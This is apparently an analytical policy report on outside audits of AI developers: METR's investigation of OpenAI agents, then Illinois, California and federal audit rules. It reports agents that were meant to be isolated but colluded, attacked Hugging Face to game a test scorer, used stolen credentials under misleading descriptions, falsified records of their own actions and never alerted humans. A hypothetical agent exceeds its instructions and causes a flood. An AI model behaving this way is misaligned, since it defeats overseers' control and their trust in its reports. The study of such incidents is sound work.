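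The first transcripts covered much less of the incident than the final set. OpenAI had selected about 285 of them by searching for signs of the break-in. On the second visit, METR took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search that METR could inspect and supplied the resulting transcripts, about 1,200 in all, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact step at which an agent wrote them, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

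This check is among the best work in the report, and OpenAI deserves credit for responding to it. But METR could not require OpenAI to provide the extra transcripts. Earlier in August, METR had offered to proceed with the smaller set if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI had at first accepted. If OpenAI had not changed its decision, METR would have had to publish conclusions based on less than a third of the activity.

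OpenAI also influenced the text of the public report. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some details of how it had trained the unreleased model. It also commented on several drafts. In response, METR made corrections and edited the text for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

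Readers' main protection is METR's statement on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe the gap, METR could have used this statement to warn readers. The statement does not cover changes of emphasis or tone, because METR made those itself.

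### What METR concluded

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been working on impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

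The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though METR saw this only in small tests.

The message count is much better supported than METR's impression that agents rarely tried to deceive humans. The count comes from a copy of the board, and only a very large error would change the overall conclusion. The impression about deception depends on an AI model having detected any attempts. An earlier search for deception missed the falsified records, which METR found only on its third visit. METR cautions that its searches could have missed stronger examples of deception.

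### Payment, free computing and the choice of model

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its standard policy, so OpenAI could not pressure it by threatening to stop paying. But METR still depends on AI companies for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

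METR admits to a similar pressure. It knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it writes that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive conclusions. The most likely effect is milder wording, or a point left out because it did not seem worth an argument, rather than a wrong number. The disclosure warns readers to be wary of gentle passages about OpenAI, but they can't tell which ones would otherwise have been harsher because the earlier drafts are private.

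METR showed some independence by pressing for better data and publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI's right to redact a report about itself would be hard to reconcile with the accountants' rule on independence in appearance. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, overstated the problem by arguing that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense", citing this right and METR's reliance on OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

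OpenAI also gave METR free use of its models, which METR values at about $400,000. This probably did little to win METR's goodwill, because METR used the credits for the investigation and could not pay salaries with them. The greater concern is that OpenAI controlled how much analysis METR could do. At first METR could process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute. OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third, which let METR search the full set of transcripts in two days. Under the original limit, METR would have had to search less or stay longer. Disclosing the value of the credits lets readers judge the size of the gift, but METR still depends on OpenAI for the computing power.

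The most serious of these problems is that METR did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers could not read them all and had copies of Sol search them, label the agents' behaviour and select examples. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it.

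METR's use of Sol in the investigation could have distorted the findings. Sol made some ordinary errors. One copy missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second copy to review the case, it replied that the first copy may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it.

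METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis, although METR noticed no specific instance. Lying was plausible because the transcripts showed Sol cooperating with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted. An accountant investigating a fraud would not ask an employee suspected of taking part to summarise the evidence, even under supervision.

METR's disclosure suggests that any bias in the report probably makes the agents look less deceptive, and perhaps more impressive, than they were. It doesn't show how many errors remain. To estimate that, someone would have to repeat the searches with an unrelated model, or have people read a random sample of transcripts in full and compare their labels with Sol's. METR believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but could not have done a similar investigation in six days. Later proposals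 for audit standards deal with how much an auditor may rely on AI tools.

### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

Some of these problems would be smaller if evaluators worked inside a company permanently, because they would not need an invitation after each incident and could watch a behaviour develop during training. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

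About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had let them go for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing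 the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI rejected the three researchers' account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but did not explain it. It said that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

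The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot publish without harming the people involved or revealing secrets. But the dispute could weaken later investigations either way. METR could not compel testimony, so it depended on staff who were willing to explain how the datasets were built and what might be missing from them. Employees who do not know which conversation could get them fired will tend to say less, and evaluators may then not learn about gaps they would need to disclose.

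OpenAI announced its first contracts on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, whose work ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards).
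- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The contract with METR suggests that OpenAI did not use the dismissals to cut METR off, as Korbak and Balesni had feared it would. The contract also confirms that METR stood to gain future access when it negotiated the wording of its August report, but does not prove that this prospect changed any conclusion.

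The new arrangements give evaluators more time than METR had in the summer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR had a similar right in August, and without it readers would not know about the redactions or the free computing.

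Critics still think the contracts fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

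A list of approved employees could prevent some disputes like Korbak's, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. It does much less for an unlisted employee who has seen something OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet. That employee has to approach the evaluators with the company's knowledge or stay silent.

### METR's report and the five questions

METR's report does poorly on the first of the five questions, whether a law or contract required it. No law did, and although the agreement of 29 July set the scope and terms, OpenAI entered it voluntarily and outsiders were not parties to it.

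METR stated its questions, described its methods and explained how it estimated the completeness of its data, so another researcher with the same transcripts could find errors in its figures. But METR did not measure OpenAI's conduct against a standard, and its scope excluded safeguards. A reader therefore cannot cite the report as a finding that OpenAI was careful or careless.

Unlike the Astra system card, METR's report names the people responsible for it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, on its opening page. Their reputations are at stake, but no professional body could discipline them.

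METR said its purpose was to form an independent understanding of the agents' behaviour, but it named no intended users. Others have since used the work for their own purposes. California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. In its reply, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI cited the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" as evidence of its openness. That fairly describes OpenAI's cooperation, but METR did not examine whether the company's safety promises were true.

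There are few sanctions for inaccuracy in METR's report. SB 53's ban on false statements could apply to OpenAI if the company misrepresented METR's findings about catastrophic risk, but it does not apply to METR. A careless report would damage METR's reputation and might lead AI companies to refuse it access in future. OpenAI could also withdraw access over an accurate report it disliked.

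## Illinois's mandatory annual audit

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's signed report. METR, by contrast, could investigate OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI agreed. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), making Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The bill had passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor must judge whether a developer followed its own safety rules, but may not have to judge whether the developer's safety tests were any good.

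### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of these companies as California's SB 53, including the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The duty to write and follow a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an audit begun that month would cover only a few weeks of compliance. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and a developer could sensibly schedule its first one for late in the year.

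Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The developer still chooses the auditor, and the Act does not prohibit it from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

### Access, publication and records

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. METR had no such right and had to ask OpenAI for each dataset. But the Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. If they cover only documents and data, the auditor can read a test's logs but can't insist on rerunning the test.

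The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These limits make sense for details that could help someone build a weapon, but they could also leave the auditor with sparse working papers, and so with little evidence to check if someone later accused it of carelessness. Accountants, by contrast, must keep enough records for an experienced outsider to follow what they did.

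The audit report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements under audit;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety rules;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them;
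- the methods, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

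The developer makes the redactions itself. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that state officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report. But the legislature exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state, so it apparently expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

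METR could tell readers whether OpenAI's redactions had removed anything important. The Illinois Act gives auditors no such right, and it lets developers bind them to confidentiality. An auditor who wants to be able to warn the public about a misleading redaction should therefore negotiate that right before starting work.

### Penalties fall on the developer

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act's main penalties, by bringing a civil action. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized if it fails to have the audit done, publishes a report that does not comply, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. Customers and insurers cannot sue under the Act.

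An unfavourable audit may describe a violation, though it is not itself one. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that audit reports could guide regulators and serve as evidence in litigation, and it advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously.

The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, even for a careless report, and requires no licence that the state could revoke. The lead auditor's signature only identifies who is responsible. The Act leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a person who lost money by relying on the report might still try to sue the auditor. Illinois has a separate statute on such claims against accountants.

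### What the auditor concludes on

Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. Cooley says it covers compliance with the whole Act, as does Skadden's memorandum *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper says it covers only the section on safety frameworks.

The wording favours DLA Piper's reading. The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency report for each new model, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and whistleblower protections are in Section 20. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed its framework's own procedures for incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them to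 the state in time.

Section 17 also supports the broader reading. It lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the Illinois Act, but only if that law requires outside audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, and those audits are at least substantially equivalent to the ones Illinois requires. That condition would be odd if Illinois auditors did not look at incident reporting. A court would probably still follow the more direct wording of Section 10, but a cautious developer could ask its auditor to cover the whole Act.

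The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. In accounting, these are the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors, such as having a second person approve each large payment. An AI developer's controls might include a rule that staff cannot delete failed test runs, or a safety officer's power to delay a release. The Act does not define "internal controls" or set a standard they must meet, so one auditor might merely describe controls that another would call inadequate.

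### A faithful developer with a weak test

Suppose a developer's framework requires every new model to take a 100-question multiple-choice quiz on pathogens. If a model scores 80 or more, the developer adds safeguards against biological misuse. A new model scores 62. Staff run the quiz as the framework prescribes, a senior officer approves the release, and the developer publishes the score. But the quiz tests only textbook facts, and the model can also guide a novice through laboratory work.

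An auditor could confirm that the company took all of its steps and report that it had substantially complied. The Illinois Act requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but sets no minimum quality for the tests. ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, would require a practitioner to consider whether the company's test was a suitable criterion before relying on it. The Act does not expressly require this.

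The ban on false statements gives the auditor the best reason to examine the quiz. If the company published only the score of 62, its statement was true, but if it also wrote that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the auditor would have to ask whether that was misleading. The Illinois ban has the same good-faith exception as California's, which would help the company if nobody had noticed the problem and other developers used similar quizzes. The auditor would then be judging whether the company had grounds for its claim, which is easier than establishing what the model can do.

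An auditor could also expose the weak test when assessing internal controls. The auditor might find that only the team that wrote the quiz had reviewed it, and could recommend an outside review without showing that the score was misleading.

A clean audit report would therefore be fairly good evidence that the company had not skipped the test, changed the score or quietly raised the threshold afterwards. It would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe to release. Cooley expects the audits to do more, including verify that safeguards work in practice. An ambitious auditor may well attempt that, but the Act doesn't clearly require it, so an insurer should read the report's methods section before relying on its conclusion.

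### The dispute over "generally accepted auditing standards"

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) for audits of financial statements, and a rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* uses the term the same way. In a financial audit, the auditor plans the work, gathers evidence, and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fairly presented under a set of accounting principles.

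Other Illinois rules that use the phrase specify who does the audit. *Preparation of Independent Audit Report*, a rule for certain state licensees published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires financial statements that follow generally accepted accounting principles and an audit by a certified public accountant with no connection to the licensee. The state's sports-betting rules, also published by the General Assembly, require an accountant or firm licensed in Illinois. SB 315 mentions neither accountants nor accounting principles.

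If the phrase has its usual meaning, it fits AI badly. A safety framework is not a financial statement, and AI safety has no equivalent of accounting principles to set out how a developer should measure and report a model's hacking ability. The AICPA's separate attestation standards, which cover subjects such as compliance with law, would suit the work better, but the Act names neither them nor any AI standard, such as ISO/IEC 42006, which covers bodies that certify AI management systems.

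The phrase may instead refer to general good auditing habits, such as planning the work, collecting enough evidence and keeping records. This reading is more plausible because the legislature wrote "consistent with", added "best practices", and asked for expertise in frontier models rather than an accounting licence. Illinois law has also used "audit" loosely before. In its guidance *Illinois State Board of Elections Campaign Committee Audits* (2015), the Illinois CPA Society explained that the election statute did not define "audit" and that the elections board did not necessarily want the level of assurance of a financial audit.

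Under the looser reading, specialists who are not accountants can do the audit. But it is also harder to show that an auditor fell below the standard, because people can disagree about what the standard is.

### Whether qualified auditors will exist by 2028

In The Korea Times (2026), James and Chase Malackowski object that the Act requires an audit from "a profession that does not exist". Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors, and no board to admit or discipline them. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from demand for such a profession, but their description is accurate.

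They don't consider the gap a flaw in the law, because they think professions usually form after someone finds a way to measure a new technology. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, and the auditing rules that followed the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The second example is less encouraging than they suggest. American accountants had formed a national professional association in 1887, so Congress could build on an existing profession, which Illinois can't do for AI auditors.

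According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field has about a year and a half between the Act's passage and the start of the audit duty to build the expertise it needs. That is probably long enough to train some teams and agree on a basic method for checking whether a developer followed its framework. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one, which would also give auditors some practice.

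The time before the audit duty begins is probably too short to settle what a good test of biological or cyber risk looks like, and the Act assigns that task to nobody. The state agency must recommend any changes to the Act in a yearly report, but the first is due on 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. The requirements could also change before then. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reports that technology lobbyists said after the signing that they would seek amendments.

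### Accounting firms or specialist evaluators

Accounting firms have more experience with the work the Act most clearly requires. The Korea Times article notes that they know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls, while specialist laboratories mostly test models. In the earlier example, an accounting firm would know how to check whether staff had followed the quiz procedure, but a specialist would be more likely to notice that the quiz was too easy.

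The Malackowskis think accounting firms will be able to hire technical staff but will find it harder to fit the new expertise into their auditing methods. The Act seems to allow for auditors who rely on hired experts, since it accepts experience of "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore sign the report and bring in a laboratory to examine the tests. This would fail if the signing partner could not tell whether the laboratory's work was sound.

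The comparison is closer on financial ties. The Act bans financial interests and does not mention research, so the article overstates the rule when it argues that many specialist laboratories have research relationships with developers that the Act forbids. Shares would clearly count as a financial interest, but free computing of the kind OpenAI gave METR is a harder case because the Act does not define the term.

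Apollo Research has a contract to study OpenAI's safeguards. If it later audited OpenAI's controls, it could end up reviewing its own advice, which could compromise the audit. The Illinois Act would require Apollo to disclose the conflict but wouldn't clearly bar it from doing the audit.

Accounting firms also have conflicts of interest. A large firm may sell consulting to the developer it audits, or build products on that developer's models. But it has many other clients, so losing one over a harsh report would hurt it less than it would hurt a small laboratory that gets most of its income from two or three AI companies. For the first audits, the best available choice is probably an accounting firm working with a laboratory that has no current contract with the developer, though there may be few such laboratories.

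### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require "very large" developers to undergo continuing assessments by federally licensed verifiers, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds for this group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, so the federal audit would cover fewer companies than Illinois's.

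It would also require the verifier to decide whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* explains. That is a harder question. In the earlier example, a verifier could hardly approve the framework without asking whether the quiz detects dangerous models. OpenAI supports the outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

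The accounting press has been more critical. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. If the company in the example had kept no record of why it chose its quiz, a verifier would have to rely on what staff remembered.

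As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. This could displace the Illinois requirement before the first audit. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It may be hard to decide which law is more protective, because Illinois covers more companies but the federal bill would require more of the auditor.

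The bill had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the debate over state rules. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

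### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
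3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and ensures that the company deals with what they reveal.

The fourth layer goes beyond the Illinois Act, which does not require a board committee to receive the audit. The outside auditor would also examine whether the controls work, and could reasonably treat a quiz that misses dangerous models as a failed control.

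But the Accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalties. It sets no qualification or independence rules for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly evaluator, keep the report private and announce that it had met its commitment. A false announcement about catastrophic risk could still breach California's ban on false statements and, from 2027, Illinois's.

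## California's register of AI auditors and its rule on audits in court

California has begun by regulating AI auditors, but it does not require AI developers to hire one, as Illinois will from 2028. Two bills became law on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their reports, records and independence. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and sets rules for how courts treat an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system. The bills make auditors more accountable for what they sign, but they do not cover most tests of what a model can do, and they give outsiders no right to see an audit report.

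### Which audits the register covers

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

A capability evaluation on its own almost certainly falls outside this definition. A laboratory that gives a model 200 hacking tasks and reports 18 successes has measured the model without examining the developer's controls. It could sell the same test in 2029 without registering, and AB 1405's rules on independence and record-keeping would not apply.

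Tests of safeguards are harder to classify. If a large developer's framework promises a filter that blocks requests about pathogens, the developer needs that filter to comply with SB 53. An outside company that tries to get past the filter and reports on whether it works as promised might well be conducting a covered audit. AB 1405 doesn't define "audit", so a tester who doesn't want to register has a reason to call the work research. A court should classify the work by what the tester examined, whatever the tester calls it. Until a court rules or the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, adopts regulations, testers of safeguards can't be sure whether their work is a covered audit.

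The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill covered audits of whether a model met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements in state law. Amendments replaced this with the wording about internal controls. AB 1405 once covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The enacted version also covers voluntary audits, which matters because California does not generally require AI systems to be audited.

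### What the report contains and who receives it

A registered auditor's report must include:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documents needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company has put in place and followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit's scope;
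- the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a statement, signed and dated by the auditor, that the audit met the Act's requirements.

The duty to describe limitations may be the most useful of these, because a registered auditor would break the law by hiding a material gap. By contrast, METR had to negotiate for the right to tell readers what its investigation of OpenAI's agents left out.

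California's signed statement is weaker than the one in Illinois, where the lead auditor certifies the results. A California auditor states only that it followed the rules, and a firm's signature appears to be enough, since the Act lets a partnership or corporation be an auditor. But the rules require the team to include people with the necessary expertise, so a firm that sent only accountants to judge a developer's biological safeguards would be signing a false statement, even if its conclusion was right.

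Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Much of AI safety has no such standards, so this duty may add little at first. To register, an auditor must file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. A dissatisfied client can then compare the auditor's work with that procedure. But the Act does not require auditors to pass an examination or other test of competence to register, and the register must state prominently that a listing is not an endorsement by the state.

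The auditor gives its report to the company it audits. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to a regulator, so an insurer or customer will see it only if the developer chooses to share it. An auditor could also argue later that it meant to serve only the developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) summarises a more open arrangement proposed by Anthropic, in which independent evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information, but developers generally could not otherwise restrict what the evaluators published.

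Auditors must keep their reports and the documentation behind the results for at least 10 years, so if a model causes harm six years after an audit, someone should still be able to check what the auditor did. In Illinois, the developer can restrict an auditor's note-taking, so there may be much less documentation to check.

### Independence and the separate route for accountants

AB 1405 bars an auditor from taking on an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee alone doesn't count as such a relationship. The rule is broader than the Illinois ban on financial interests and could cover a large gift of computing power like the one OpenAI made to METR.

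Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, including any process, control or assessment that they materially designed or operated for the company. Apollo Research, which is studying OpenAI's safeguards under contract, could still audit OpenAI if it had only commented on those safeguards, but it could not audit a monitoring system it had helped to design. Illinois does not clearly forbid such an audit.

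The rules on changing jobs are looser. An auditing firm can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. But individual auditors only have to avoid seeking or accepting a job with the developer while they are working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months afterwards. Under the enacted version, they can apply as soon as the audit ends, so the hope of a well-paid job could still lead them to soften the report.

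Licensed accountants can meet the Act's independence rules by complying with California's accountancy law and with the code of conduct and attestation standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. They can meet the requirements for the report's contents in the same way, as long as the report addresses the Act's subject matter. This is most likely because the accountants' rules already cover most of the same matters, and a state board can take away an accountant's licence. Without this exception, accountants would have to follow two sets of rules that might conflict. SB 813 likewise directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and avoid duplicated work.

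The exception makes more sense for independence than for expertise. The AICPA code requires accountants to be competent, but it doesn't define competence in AI safety. The attestation standards also allow anything from reasonable assurance to agreed-upon procedures, and AB 1405 sets no minimum level. Two lawful reports on the same controls could therefore offer very different amounts of assurance.

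### Sanctions for a bad audit

The agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, which anyone can submit through its website. Auditing firms may not stop their employees from reporting violations or retaliate against them for doing so. This protection could be important because a junior member of the team may be the only person who knows that a partner left a failed control out of the audit report.

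If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. From 2029, removal would end an auditor's covered work in California, much as losing a licence would. If the auditor is an accountant, the agency refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

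AB 1405 sets no fines and gives neither developers nor outsiders a new right to sue. It specifies no penalty for selling audits without registering, although California's general law against unlawful business practices would probably provide one.

The enacted AB 1405 also does not expressly ban auditors from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact. A deliberate lie would still breach the duty to report with objective and impartial judgement, and the law of fraud would still apply. The omission matters more for careless errors, because an honest, independent and well-qualified auditor can still miscount. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have helped, because it required the state to consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when deciding whether to suspend any AI auditor, and did not limit this to deliberate ones. The enacted SB 813 keeps that provision only for IVOs.

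### Independent verification organisations

An IVO is an AI auditor that the state has designated as having shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to assess them. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free of the assessed company's control. Designation should therefore be much stronger evidence of an auditor's ability than registration. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending designations, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and other failures.

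An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses but, as in Illinois, neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a favourable report, though it can still replace a strict IVO the following year. The ban on operational dependence may also disqualify an IVO that could do its analysis only on computers lent by the developer, as METR did.

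SB 813's definitions aren't fully consistent. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and AI auditors audit internal controls, but an IVO's expertise is in the risks of a model. Under a later clause, IVOs don't have to do compliance audits to register. The best reading is probably that a laboratory specialising in capability evaluations can become an IVO, but the agency should make this clear in its criteria.

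The law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, therefore overstates what it does when he describes California as "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to report what they found at any company.

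The June draft would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for the legal minimum and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The enacted law has no commission. It only requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it sets its criteria for IVOs, so California will decide who is qualified to assess a model without first deciding how safe the model must be.

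### What an audit would do in a lawsuit

The first version of SB 813 on AI would have let the Attorney General designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, and given developers a complete defence against lawsuits if one of them had certified the model. Legislators weakened this protection in stages, which could change the outcome of a case like the following one.

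An AI agent is updating software for a water company. It exceeds its instructions, switches off a pump and floods a factory, causing $20 million in damage. The factory's owner sues the developer for negligence. A certifier had approved the agent four months earlier, but had tested it only on tasks shorter than an hour. The developer had also ignored an engineer's warning that the agent tended to exceed its instructions on longer tasks.

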